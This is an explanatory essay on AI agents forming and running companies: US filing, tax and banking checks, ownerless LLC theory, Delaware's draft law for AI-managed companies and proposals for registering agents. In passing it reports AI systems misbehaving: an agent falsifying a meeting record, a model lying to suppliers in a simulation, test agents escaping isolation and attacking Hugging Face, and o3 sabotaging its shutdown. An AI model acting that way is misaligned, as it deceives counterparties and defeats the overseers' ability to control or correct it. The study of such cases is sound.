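ClawBank said that Manfred formed the company without being directly instructed to. The claim is hard to assess without the agent's full instructions, because an agent with company-formation tools and the persona of a fictional entrepreneur may need little prompting to form a company. A later ClawBank test suggests how Conder uses such terms. Two incorporated AI agents agreed on the sale of a logo and signed a contract, which Conder said was "not a scripted demo". But according to Unchained, he had told them to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

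Manfred may not have been the first either. Voss Consulting Group's *Day 1*, an anonymous, unverified post online by February 2026, describes an AI that took 47 minutes to draft and submit the papers for a Wyoming LLC, with "no signature verification". In the post, the state approved the company a few days later, but the bank flagged the company's application because of its unusual business structure.

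### The state filing

Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), "one or more persons" must sign the document that creates an LLC and deliver it to the Secretary of State. As in Delaware, the document must name a local representative, who in Ohio must also sign it. Ohio's general definition of "person" covers individuals and organisations such as corporations, but doesn't mention software.

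If Manfred typed Conder's name with his permission, Conder signed the document using software. If Manfred typed its own name, the filing was arguably defective, though the office might not have noticed.

Ohio's registry collects little that would identify the signer. The Ohio Secretary of State's *Start a Limited Liability Company in Ohio* (2021) tells applicants to remove personal information and warns that the office may reject a document containing a Social Security number. Because filings are public, this protects people from identity theft, but it also means the public record can't prove who a signer is.

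Those public filings are the obvious place to check ClawBank's story. The articles of Aineko LLC should show who signed for the company and who agreed to receive its legal papers. The press reports give neither name.

### The tax number

To get an EIN, a company submits Form SS-4, either on paper or through the IRS website. The form must name a "responsible party", the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. Under the IRS's instructions, this must be a natural person unless the applicant is a government body, and it cannot be a nominee, someone with only temporary authority to act while the company is being set up. An authorised person signs the form under penalties of perjury.

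BlockEden.xyz reports that Manfred used the website and received the number within seconds. The online application requires the responsible party's own taxpayer number. Manfred doesn't have one, so it most likely entered Conder's. BlockEden.xyz pointed out that otherwise the form must have contained something the IRS would consider false.

Conder could probably be named truthfully, because the IRS looks at who can direct the company and its money in practice. A developer who can switch off the agent and take over its accounts fits that description, even if he leaves daily decisions to the agent. If Manfred really had sole control, there would be nobody to name.

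The IRS issues only one EIN per responsible party per day. This would slow down someone who wanted an AI agent to set up a hundred companies, but they could still finish in a little over three months.

### The bank account

ClawBank stressed that the account was FDIC-insured, which means the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation protects deposits if the bank fails. The bank's insured status doesn't mean that any regulator approved an AI agent as a customer.

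When a company opens an account, US rules require the bank to identify and verify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company. The bank must also verify one individual who controls or manages the company, such as its chief executive. If a company has ten equal owners, none of them reaches the 25% threshold, but the bank must still verify one person who controls or manages it.

Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in March that AI agents can't open bank accounts because they fail these checks. Rentier Digital presents Manfred as getting around this less than two months later. More probably, Conder passed the check and Manfred handled the other steps. An account opened without a human's details would mean that the bank broke the rules or that someone deceived it.

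Banks' checks on businesses can fail without any AI. *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, August 2026) describes an $11 million scheme in which criminals changed or invented state registry records, then posed as the businesses to open accounts at about 30 institutions. Eight people pleaded guilty. A false entry can fool a bank that trusts the registry, and an AI agent could make it cheaper to produce many of them. Ohio offers companies free alerts when someone changes their filings, which helps real businesses whose records are altered but not the victims of an invented business.

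### Services that form companies for AI agents

Businesses that sell company formation to AI agents describe a larger human role than ClawBank did, although their descriptions are also advertising. The financial technology company Meow launched its service on May 28. Arvanaghi (2026) promised in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* that each AI agent could have its own LLC, bank account and card.

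In *Form Your LLC in Claude*, on Meow's website, Crawford (2026) described using an AI agent to register a company. He told the agent what type of company he wanted, where to register it, what to call it and who would own it. He then proved his identity on his phone with a driver's licence, a selfie and his Social Security number. A separate company, Plaid, handled the check, so the AI model never saw these details. The agent registered the company in Delaware, applied for its EIN and sent the bank application, which the partner bank reviewed before opening the account.

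Crawford called the identity check the only human step, but he had also answered questions about where the company's money came from. Meow said on another page, *The One-Prompt Business*, that fully automated LLC formation by agents "doesn't exist yet", though that page may predate the launch.

Even after the account opens, Meow doesn't let an agent move money on its own by default. The owner has to switch on transfers and set the limits. According to Meow's *Founder Identity Verification*, founders without a US taxpayer number can go through formation with a passport and an address check, but the partner bank decides whether that is enough.

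A rival company, doola, is less strict about identity. In June, doola (2026) announced that AI agents could use its service to form a US company for people anywhere in the world, even if they lack US residency or a Social Security number. According to the *Business Formation and Compliance API*, doola doesn't check identities directly, and formation usually doesn't require identity checks. The user still has to name the company's owners and the responsible party for the IRS. A doola representative on Product Hunt said that the agent confirms all the details with the user before filing.

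That confirmation can catch a misspelled name or the wrong state, but not a user who is lying about who they are. Naive, which forms companies through doola, requires all founders to pass an identity check first. Customers of the same formation service can therefore face strict or lax checks, depending on which company offers it to them.

Clawprint, another service, divides the roles most clearly. According to Labasky's *Clawprint-skill*, a human sponsor owns the company and passes an identity check, and its operating agreement lets the AI agent run the business. Manfred's real position is probably similar. However, the site that distributes Clawprint's software has flagged it as suspicious, which is a good reason not to give Clawprint a Social Security number.

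Verifying who owns an agent's company doesn't make the owner pay for damage the company causes. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends a separate company for each agent so that anyone with a claim against one company can collect only from that company's assets. Businesses have long separated risks this way, and it's reasonable when each company has enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do. But if an agent's LLC holds $500 and causes a loss of $50,000, the victim may recover almost nothing. Courts can sometimes make owners pay, for instance if they mixed the company's money with their own, but the victim has to sue and prove it.

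### A company whose founder leaves

Even if a human has to form the company, software might control it afterwards. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A person forms an LLC as its only owner, or member. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to carry out a certain program's decisions, and then resigns. The LLC now has no owner, but it can still hold property and make contracts. No court has to recognize the software as a person, because the company is already a legal person.

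LLC statutes generally dissolve a company that has no members. The uniform model law, which many states have adopted in some form, does so after 90 days. Bayern argued that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. If that argument failed, the founder could create two LLCs, make each the owner of the other, and resign from both.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, rejected this interpretation in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). The drafters had assumed an LLC would have members, and he thought courts would be unlikely to let a gap in the text produce a company without any. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts shouldn't be expected to ignore the statutes just because the result is surprising. Bayern's reading fits the statutes' wording better, but a judge faced with an ownerless company that had harmed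 someone would have strong reasons to side with Scherer.

The idea has supporters beyond Bayern. A 2026 *Fortune* article by backers of Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies cited a 2023 essay in *Science*, which found that several states' laws don't clearly forbid an AI-run company with no humans.

A memberless company would still have practical difficulties. It must tell the IRS within 60 days if its responsible party changes, and the replacement must also be human. Its bank would want to know who now controls it. But if nobody reports the founder's resignation, the tax number and bank account will probably keep working, at least until something prompts a review.

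Instead of resigning, the founder can remain the owner on paper and never look at what the company does. This doesn't depend on a clever reading of the statute, and the result for a supplier or a victim is much the same, except that there is still an owner they can find. An owner who has lost interest therefore seems a more likely problem than one who has followed Bayern's plan.

### LoPucki's warnings

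Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, accepted Bayern's argument and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. A human manager may refuse to break the law for fear of prison, which is no threat to a program. A company would also give the program a legal identity, so it could trade and build up wealth without its customers realising that no human was in charge.

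He doubted that governments could stop this, because states and countries compete for the fees they earn from registering companies. A company can usually do business far from where it registered, so if one state banned companies controlled by software, they could register in another or move there. A ban would also be hard to enforce, since most governments don't know who controls the companies they register.

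The warning about crime is open to doubt. The New Jersey fraud ring managed with human members, and a program may attract less notice by using a cryptocurrency wallet, which requires no registration or bank. A company leaves a record that investigators can follow, and courts can seize its assets. But many landlords, suppliers and banks won't deal with an anonymous wallet, so a criminal program that needs them would benefit from having a company. It could also pay someone to act as the owner, leaving the police with a suspect who might know very little.

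The evidence on competition is mixed. BlockEden.xyz predicted in May that Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada would compete to attract companies run by AI agents, and Delaware's draft law fits that prediction, although it would admit only approved companies. But Ohio, where Manfred's company is registered, has been considering a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood, according to Rentier Digital. Such a bill might not affect Aineko LLC, since the legal person is the company, not the software. The UK has tightened its rules, which suggests that competition doesn't always prevent governments from doing so.

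### Who has to disclose the owners

The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, came close to addressing LoPucki's point about unknown controllers in the United States. It required most companies to tell the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit who owned at least 25% of them or substantially controlled them. In March 2025, the unit exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report. A company formed in Ohio in May 2026 therefore didn't have to report its owners or controllers, although BlockEden.xyz lists the Act among Manfred's legal problems.

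Ohio's reporting rules don't make up for this. Ohio LLCs file no regular reports with the state, according to Topograph, a company that sells registry data, so nobody has to confirm each year that Aineko LLC still has an owner or that the owner is monitoring it.

The IRS should have the name of the company's responsible party, and the company's bank should have verified someone's identity. But tax law keeps the IRS record confidential, and a bank won't normally tell a stranger about its customers. A supplier with an unpaid bill would have to start with the names on the Ohio filing and might need a court order to learn more. The IRS and bank checks therefore help the authorities much more than they help people who lose money.

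In the UK, a company must have at least one human director. Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity through a government service or an authorised firm, such as an accountant. So have people with significant control, who usually hold more than 25% of the shares or votes. Existing directors had about a year to comply. An AI agent could still prepare the application, but it couldn't be the director.

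The UK had good reason to introduce the checks. In July 2025, Tax Policy Associates (2025) described fraudsters who had registered a company called "UBS Group AG Ltd", after the Swiss bank. When the authorities forced them to change the name to "14695023 Ltd", they renamed the company "Goldman Sachs Finance Ltd". Tax Policy Associates also asked a formation agent, a business that registers companies for customers, how strangers could use its software to do this. The firm replied that it saw applications only after the registry had processed them and couldn't block them.

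An identity check would make such fraudsters easier to trace, but it wouldn't by itself stop a verified person from choosing a misleading company name. It also wouldn't show who runs the company, since a director could pass the check, give an AI agent the passwords and then ignore the company. Still, a creditor could find a verified director's name on the public register without going to court, whereas an Ohio filing may contain only a name that nobody checked.

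## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

Manfred's company is an ordinary LLC, so it formally needs people even if an AI agent makes the decisions. Delaware is considering a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), that an AI agent would manage openly. One named owner would have to keep enough money in it. In exchange, the owner usually wouldn't have to pay for any harm the AI agent caused beyond what the company could cover.

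A state committee proposed the law in June 2026. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a 36-page draft dated June 2. One chapter would create the AIC. Another would set up a "regulatory sandbox", a temporary supervised trial that an owner would have to join before forming an AIC.

### A company with a software manager

Section 81-102 defines an AI agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The owner chooses one to manage the AIC. Under section 81-301, an owner whose AIC loses its AI agent must run the business itself and find a replacement within 30 days.

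The draft also makes the manager "an agent of the AIC". To make that possible, it counts an AI agent as a "person" where that word refers to the manager. A supplier who received an order from the AI agent could then rely on the ordinary rules about an agent's authority, without having to argue over whether the software was a tool.

An AIC has exactly one owner, which the draft calls the member. Section 81-201 prevents one AIC from owning another, and section 81-601 requires an AIC without an owner to close. These rules block at least the simple forms of both of Bayern's methods for creating an ownerless company. There may still be a gap, because an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC that owns an AIC. Officials would have to check who owns each applicant.

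The owner forms the AIC by signing a certificate under penalty of perjury. Unlike an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate, it must name the owner. It must also state that an AI agent manages the company and describe the company's purpose in reasonable detail. Section 81-203 allows any lawful purpose except banking. The certificate is public, and the company's name must include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for, so a supplier should notice that an AI agent manages the company.

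Section 81-301 requires the AI agent to document every action in a signed record. The signature can be an electronic mark, so software could add it automatically. But an agent could sign a false record. Claudius, the shopkeeping agent in Project Vend, recorded a meeting that never took place. A log compiled by ordinary code from the company's bank and email accounts would be more reliable, but the draft doesn't require one.

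Section 8010 requires the owner to keep these records for at least two years after its part in the trial ends. That may be too short, because section 81-604 lets some people sue a closed AIC for up to three years after it publishes a notice that it is closing.

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who did most of the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, that AI agents could sign contracts or even file and defend lawsuits. But under section 81-702 of the draft, only the owner may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce the company's rights. This limit is sensible because AI can produce court filings so easily, although the AI agent could presumably still draft the complaint.

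### The supervised trial

A committee with ten voting members would decide on applications. They would include the Secretary of State, who would chair the committee, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of Delaware's AI Commission. The governor would appoint four of the other six, and the Secretary of State two. The Secretary of State or her designee would also run the trial day to day, and she would set the minimum capital. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and nobody could appeal its decision.

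Applicants must be organisations formed in Delaware. The chapter on AICs allows an individual owner, but the trial's rules don't, so the owner would often be a company with its own limited liability.

Under section 8005, an applicant must describe the risks to its customers and to the public, explain how it would end the test, and prove that both it and the AIC have adequate capital. It must also swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the AI agent. The draft doesn't require anyone to test that ability. The committee can set conditions, so it could require a shutdown drill before the AIC opens, which would be easy to add.

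Switching off the software doesn't end the contracts it has signed. Section 8009 therefore requires the owner to carry out any continuing duties or find someone else who will.

An applicant can ask for exemptions from Delaware's regulations and licensing rules. The agency that enforces a rule can veto the exemption, and the state's criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. When Spotlight Delaware asked which exemptions companies might want, Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, said "we'll find out when people apply". Legislators would therefore have to approve the trial without knowing which protections it might suspend.

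During the trial, an AIC could test its business only with other organisations, so Andon Market, which sells to walk-in customers, couldn't take part. This restriction probably protects consumers better than any warning could.

Before dealing with another organisation, the AIC must disclose the owner's contact details and the liability shield. It must also explain how to complain, that the test is temporary and that Delaware doesn't endorse it. An organisation that goes ahead agrees that any dispute over the deal can be heard only in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. None of this helps someone who never chose to deal with the AIC, such as a business whose website the AI agent accidentally takes offline.

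Each test could last up to 24 months and the whole trial 30 months. The Act would expire 36 months after becoming law, and the draft doesn't explain what would happen to claims still open then. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend an owner from the trial and order its AIC to close if she had reasonable grounds to believe the owner had broken the law or gone beyond the approved plan.

The public would see little of this because Section 8011 exempts the records that officials collect from Delaware's public records law, though officials may share them with other agencies. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identifies this as the proposal's main transparency problem. A company thinking of hiring an AIC could look up the AIC's owner and purpose, but probably couldn't find out whether officials had investigated it. The committee must publish a final report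 within six months of the last test, which is too late to help anyone who dealt with an AIC during the trial. Officials have good reasons to keep trade secrets confidential, but they could publish short incident reports without revealing any.

### When the owner has to pay

Section 81-303 gives the owner of an AIC the same limited liability as the owner of an LLC. People harmed by a company sometimes sue its owner by arguing that the company was merely the owner's instrument or legal agent. The section also protects the owner of an AIC from being held liable on either ground alone if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the harmful act.

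To meet that standard, the AIC must have enough capital for its kind of business and be able to keep operating and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than the minimum capital. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or safe short-term investments.

Even if the AIC has enough capital, its owner is liable in two situations:

- The owner used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines "willful" broadly, so it covers someone who should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.
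- The owner caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the stated purpose.

The liability shield doesn't cover the owner's own conduct either, because Section 81-302 preserves other laws that make owners liable for it. An owner who ignored warnings that their AI agent was faulty could still face a negligence claim.

### A $1 million loss

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $100,000. A Delaware company owns an AIC whose stated purpose is to store and organise other businesses' records. The AIC has $150,000 in cash and no debts. Its AI agent deletes a customer's database by mistake, and the customer loses $1 million.

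If the owner left the $150,000 in place, the AIC was probably adequately capitalised when the agent deleted the database. The new $1 million debt doesn't change that, because the test applies at the time of the act. The customer can collect $150,000 from the AIC, but can't hold the owner liable for the remaining $850,000 just by calling the AIC the owner's instrument or agent. The customer could still argue that $150,000 was never enough for a business that looks after valuable databases, or that the owner was itself careless.

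If the owner had withdrawn $120,000 before the accident, leaving $30,000, the AIC would have been about $70,000 short of the minimum. Section 81-402 requires the owner to make up the difference, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty, so the customer should get about $100,000 in total.

To recover the other $900,000, the customer could try to prove that the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent, an argument the draft no longer blocks. This might be harder to prove against an owner who left everything to the software than against one who supervised it closely, because the hands-off owner exercised less control.

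The duty to add capital also creates a conflict in the first version of the example. After the deletion, the AIC owes $1 million, so it needs more than $1.1 million in assets to be adequately capitalised again. Section 81-402 requires the owner to contribute whatever is necessary to keep it adequately capitalised. Read literally, this section requires the owner to add more than $950,000, and the customer gets all its money. But under section 81-303 the owner isn't liable for the AIC's debts even "by way of contribution".

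A court would have to decide which section prevails. If the duty to add capital covers losses like this one, the shield protects the owner from very little. The drafters more likely meant the duty to cover only shortfalls that existed before the accident, but they should write that into the bill.

Finally, suppose that the AIC has its full $150,000 but the AI agent starts offering payroll services, which are outside the AIC's stated purpose, and sends $1 million of a customer's wages to the wrong accounts. If the owner knew about the payroll business, or should have known, it is presumably liable for the $850,000 that the AIC can't pay. The owner can read all of the AI agent's records, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known. But a busy AI agent might write thousands of records a day, and a court might not expect the owner to read every one.

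The AIC might also use its stated purpose against the customer, by arguing that the customer knew the AIC had no power to run a payroll. Section 81-103 treats outsiders as knowing what is in the AIC's public filings, and section 81-204 gives the AIC powers only within its stated purpose. A court could reject the argument as unfair, because the draft keeps the general principles of equity.

| | The AIC pays | The owner pays | The customer may still lose |
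|---|---|---|---|
| Capital kept up | $150,000 | Nothing, unless it was careless or a court enforces the duty to add capital in full | Up to $850,000 |
| Capital withdrawn | $30,000 | About $70,000, or more if the customer proves a further claim | Up to $900,000 |
| Outside the purpose | $150,000 | $850,000, if it knew or should have known | Nothing, if the owner can pay |

The owner may not be able to pay, because it could be an LLC that owns little besides the AIC. The LLC's own owners wouldn't normally be liable for its debts. An applicant must prove it has adequate capital, but the draft doesn't expressly require it to keep that capital afterwards.

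Compulsory insurance could fill much of this gap. Section 81-704 allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it. Policies might be hard to find at first, since The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes AICs as arguably "an entirely new challenge" for insurers that cover company directors and officers.

### What the AI agent knew and intended

The majority in the Quoine case looked at what the programmer knew. Section 81-103 instead presumes that the AIC and its AI agent know any fact that the AI agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

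Suppose an AIC's modern AI model sold ether at 250 times the market price, as B2C2's software did. A court would probably presume that the AIC knew the price was absurd, because the model could easily have worked this out. The buyer would have a much better chance of undoing the trade, and nobody would need to ask what a programmer was thinking years earlier.

The words "can derive" are very broad, because a large AI model could work out a vast number of facts if asked the right questions, including many that never came up in the transaction. The AIC can presumably present evidence against a presumption, but the draft gives no guidance on what evidence would be enough.

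These presumptions apply to the AI agent and the AIC, not to the owner. If an AI agent lied to suppliers about rival bids, as Claude Opus 5 did in a simulation, a supplier could probably win a lawsuit against the AIC. To make the owner pay for the fraud, the supplier would have to show that the owner "used" the AIC to commit it. An owner who told the AI agent to maximise profit and never checked how it did so may not have "used" the AIC in that sense.

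The liability rule has a serious weakness. The owner can withdraw profits from the AI agent's dishonesty as long as enough capital remains in the company, but it may lose no more than it invested. A better rule would make the owner liable if it profited from a fraud that a reasonable review of the records would have revealed.

### The supporters' case

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) is the fullest public defence of the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail, and that giving these companies a legal identity would provide "a defined target" for claims. Without a supervised legal option in the United States, they expect the activity to move abroad or to anonymous systems that no court can reach.

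People can already bring claims against an ordinary LLC. The draft would also require a publicly named owner, a minimum amount of capital, a record of the AI agent's actions and a sworn promise that someone can shut the agent down. These are real improvements over an Ohio or Delaware LLC for lenders and suppliers to an AI-run company.

But the new legal form would be optional. Someone who wants an AI agent to run a business could still set up an ordinary LLC without a committee's approval or minimum capital, and still have an owner's usual protection from its debts. The businesses that most need supervision would therefore have the least reason to apply. If only careful companies volunteer, the trial could make AI-run companies look safer than they are.

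Callahan argued instead that AI agents are already doing business without anyone clearly accountable for their mistakes. He told his committee in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. His point about accountability seems overstated, because US statutes on automated contracts already normally bind the software's user. A company that now runs an AI agent directly could even reduce its own exposure by moving the agent into an AIC.

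#### Who would benefit

Nay has a commercial interest in the plan. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reported that his company, Norm Ai, sells software that helps companies comply with rules. It also pointed out that his article with Patibanda-Sanchez was written by the official who would run the trial and the founder of a firm helping to build it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies to take part. *Fortune* first published their article on July 13 under a headline saying that the Secretary of State "partners with Norm Ai". A version dated the next day had a headline that didn't mention the company.

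None of this makes the argument wrong, but legislators should get independent advice before deciding what AICs must record and report, because Norm Ai might sell the software for doing it.

The state has a financial interest too. Taxes and fees from companies based in Delaware bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit" to the state's finances. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so a hundred would bring in only $100,000. The larger sums would come if Delaware made AICs permanent, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do if the trial goes well. LoPucki warned about this kind of incentive, and Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee that judges the trial.

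### Too little protection, or too much

*Delaware Contemplates an “Artificial Intelligence Company”* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor, questioned whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The text offers at least two reasons to share that doubt. A creditor might use the duty to add capital to make the owner pay for a large loss, and anyone harmed can still sue the owner for its own carelessness. Jenkins objected to the protection itself, asking why anyone would want to shield the owners of Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, from liability.

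Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the shield was too generous and its supporters hadn't adequately justified it. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports his view, citing the *Financial Times*. Whether Lipton or Baker is closer to the truth depends largely on how a court would interpret the duty to add capital. That uncertainty is bad for owners, who can't tell how much they are risking, and for customers, who can't tell how much they could recover.

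On October 26, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, warning that the plan could help owners escape liability for reckless or harmful acts by AI. He asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and said his investigation could lead to a federal law limiting what states may do on AI. He also feared that companies might use such state programmes to capture their regulators and shut out competitors, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), a summary of Ars Technica's report.

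The draft partly supports Comer on liability. If the AI agent does something reckless within the AIC's stated purpose, and the AIC has enough capital, the owner isn't liable for that alone. But the draft doesn't protect an owner who was also reckless, for example by giving the AI agent dangerous powers without testing it. Comer's warning applies best to owners who behave reasonably, or at least can't be proved to have been careless, and still profit from a business that causes more harm than it can pay for.

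His concern about capture is also reasonable. A small committee could exempt chosen companies from state rules, its decisions couldn't be appealed, and most of its records would be secret. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule for committee members, although the state's general ethics laws may apply. Requiring the committee to publish each exemption and the reasons for it would address much of the problem without ending the trial.

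### A bill nobody has introduced yet

As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly, according to Quinn. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who worked on it, expected legislators to consider it in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members in each house because it creates a tax and fees. Meyer's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing Comer's letter. The governor had seemed enthusiastic in April, when the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that a US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin. Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to Delaware's AI initiative.

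Argentina is considering a similar idea on a national scale. In a *Financial Times* article, President Javier Milei proposed letting machines run companies, along with lower taxes and less regulation of AI, to attract AI companies (Jaureguy, 2026, *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA*). The government's deregulation ministry calls the new type of company "sociedades automatizadas", or automated companies (Lanzi, 2026, *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*). By June 24, the Senate was considering the proposal, and iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026) described digital entities that autonomous systems would manage using blockchains.

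The two proposals may differ on who is legally responsible. Delaware would give legal personality to a company that must have an owner. Argentina's bill would give it to AI itself, according to an EFE news agency report in ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Experts told EFE that the bill was an unprecedented leap into the void and would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity". La Nación's *Las incógnitas y oportunidades alrededor de las sociedades administradas por IA* (2026) describes the companies as semi-autonomous, which suggests that people might keep a role. If the final law doesn't require an owner, someone with a claim against an Argentine AI company could have nobody else to claim from once the company ran out of money.

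*The Economist* also fiercely criticized the Argentine plan, but Milei proudly shared the article on social media in August, according to La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026).

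## Proposals to register AI agents or require a responsible human

Under Delaware's draft law, each company would have one AI agent as its manager. But a program can start a hundred copies of itself in minutes, give each a task and delete them all the same day. If one copy takes out a loan or breaks into a network, the victim has to work out which program acted and who should be held responsible. One proposal is a new kind of company for groups of AI agents. Other proposals would require a named human to be responsible for every company, or give the AI itself some legal rights.

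### How many agents there are

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a group of small, cheap models to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to the home because it has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The records name an agent that nobody recognises, and the small models no longer exist.

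It's unclear how many agents this story contains. Variengien (2026) points out in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency* that "an AI" in everyday speech can mean a trained model, one running instance of it, or a persona that several models share.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which means connecting each act to a human who can answer for it, from thick identity. Thick identity means sorting the programs themselves into lasting agents, each with its own consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the right agent.

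Thin identity was enough to find the responsible company after a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and carried out the attack. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), investigators found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Nobody had to tell the agents apart to know they were OpenAI's. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). Finding a defendant would have been much harder if the 1,200 agents had belonged to hundreds of strangers.

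Arbel and colleagues think the law needs thick identity too, because the human may be abroad, have no money, or have taken reasonable care but been unable to foresee what the agent did. They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Punishing only Walmart would do little to deter the employee, who knows about the plan and can most easily stop it. They argue that AI agents also respond to costs and penalties, whether or not they are conscious.

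A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. In another of their examples, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If the twins don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna can confess to everything and give her money to Betty before a court seizes it.

Copies of an AI agent could do the same. Suppose an agent that runs an online shop copies itself. One copy borrows $50,000, sends the money to the other copy and shuts down without repaying the lender.

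If both copies used their owner's name and bank account, the copying makes little difference, because the owner owes the debt and still has the money. The lender is worse off if each copy acted for a separate LLC, because the LLC that borrowed the money no longer has it. US law generally lets creditors undo a transfer meant to cheat them, or one that an insolvent company made without getting fair value. The lender could therefore pursue the second LLC, if the lender can find that company before the money moves again.

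### One company for many copies

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity owned by humans and run by a group of AI agents. Its owners' names would have to be disclosed, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land.

An A-corp would act through a digital certificate that proves which company is acting, and anything done without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's act. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other agents. One copy of an agent might be allowed to spend $100 and another $10,000, and a public register would show both limits. A seller could then refuse an $800 order from the first copy. If the seller accepted the order, it would find it hard to argue later that the copy had appeared to have authority.

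In the earlier example of the design firm whose agent ordered 100 chairs, the seller could have looked up the $2,000 limit. But a public limit would also show dishonest sellers how much they could overcharge.

If both copies of the shop agent work for the same A-corp, the lender has little to worry about. The A-corp borrowed the money and still owns it, whichever copy controls it and whichever has shut down. This is the proposal's best feature, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how many agents there are.

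The case is harder if the second copy runs a different A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the manager of an A-corp to share control only with agents it trusts to pursue the same goals, because an AI agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal. They expect A-corps that choose badly to lose their resources and close. They predict that each surviving A-corp will behave like a single agent with steady goals and will obey the law to avoid paying damages.

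This explains why an A-corp would keep out agents with different goals, but not why agents with the same goals would stay in one A-corp. Two like-minded copies could recreate the problem of the twins by each running an A-corp, with the first borrowing and the second saving. Human business groups already divide their assets between subsidiaries for similar reasons. The public record of owners would help the lender find the second A-corp, but a court would still have to undo the transfer.

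There is some evidence that AI models treat having other copies as a kind of survival. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Losing one of several copies may therefore be a mild penalty for such a model.

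The certificate also helps lenders more than it helps victims of accidents and crimes. An agent needs a certificate to sign a loan agreement but not to break into a network, so the unknown agent in the FBI story might not have had one to trace.

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough. They want legal requirements at points that agents can't easily avoid, such as access to US markets and computing power. If every company that rents out servers required a certificate, an unregistered copy of an agent would have trouble finding somewhere to run. That may not hold for long. Blycha and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic published in October 2026, "AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter".

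### Thousands of companies with nobody to imprison

LoPucki feared that companies run by software would mostly serve criminals, but Arbel and colleagues think the company form would make AI easier to govern. More recently, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) revives LoPucki's worry and warns against "machine corporations", or M-corps, which no human runs. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

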